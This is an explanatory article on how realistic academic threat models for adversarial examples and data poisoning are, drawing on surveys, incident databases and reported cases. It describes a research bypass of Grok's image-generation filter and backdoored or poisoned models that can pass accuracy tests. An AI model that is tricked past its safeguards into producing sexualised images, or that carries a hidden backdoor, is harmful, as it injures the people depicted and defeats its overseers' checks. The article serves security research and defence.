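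Attackers may not bother with adversarial examples when they can simply ask a model for what they want. In late 2025, users had Grok generate millions of sexualised images, mostly of women, according to a New York Times report that Zhang and colleagues cite. The social network X, which offers Grok, then tightened its filters for pictures of women, and Grok began to refuse requests to remove their clothing while still accepting them for men. Zhang and colleagues altered AI-generated pictures of women so that the model would take them for men, and an image generator from the same company accepted 81% of the requests, compared with none for the unaltered pictures. This bypass was a demonstration rather than a real attack, but together with the 2025 misuse it supports the argument that blocking an easy method can create a use for a harder one.

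Older catalogues of attacks often mix real attacks with researchers' tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. In some, researchers had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

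The number of incidents also depends on the definition. If an adversarial example is any input that someone designs to make a model fail, then spammers and phishers produce them every day. If the definition requires a small, optimised change to a correctly classified input, confirmed cases are very rare.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) provides rare evidence of cases that never reached the news. Of 139 people who worked with machine learning, 24 said that someone or something had got round their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the learning itself. Three were evasion cases. In one, job seekers sent many applications to work out what a system rewarded. The other two were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. The remaining two cases were poisoning. One respondent reported that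 employees of a partner company, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. These workers did not need to optimise anything or hide changes in the pixels, because they controlled the labels.

### Which assumptions look realistic

For adversarial examples, the most realistic attacker now has no access to the target's parameters, makes few or no queries, and prepares the attack on public models. The survey and the attacks on vision-language models support this. White-box access to a private model is uncommon, but it is still a sensible assumption when testing a defence, since parameters can leak and many companies build on public models. A fixed limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, is easier to justify as a way to measure robustness than as a description of real attackers, most of whom only need to preserve the content or avoid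 suspicion.

In most cases, it seems unrealistic to assume that an outsider who poisons a company's training data controls 10% to 30% of it. An attacker could more plausibly place a small number of documents on public websites, or poison a model that a company then downloads and fine-tunes. Almost half of the respondents in 2023 fine-tuned other people's models. The case of the sabotaged labels also suggests that researchers should pay more attention to insiders who use crude methods. The evidence on poisoned websites and downloaded models mainly shows that such attacks are possible, not that anyone has carried one out.

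### What victims do not report

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 1,366 separate incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2026, but most reports contain only basic facts and would not show whether someone had optimised an input. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the same database and found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems. An adversarial example that nobody recognised would probably be classified as an unreliable output.

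Victims may not notice an attack, because a successful adversarial example looks like an ordinary mistake and a model with a backdoor can pass its accuracy tests. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers clustered so evenly around 50 that the researchers could not use them.

Companies that do notice an attack may still not report it. A detailed report could expose private data, and the experts in Pustozerova and colleagues' study warn that attackers could also target the reporting system. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, a duty that Pustozerova and colleagues say applies from 2 August 2026. The duty to keep logs, however, has been postponed. Once it applies, companies will have to keep logs for only six months, and an attacker who corrupts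 a system gradually may go unnoticed for longer.
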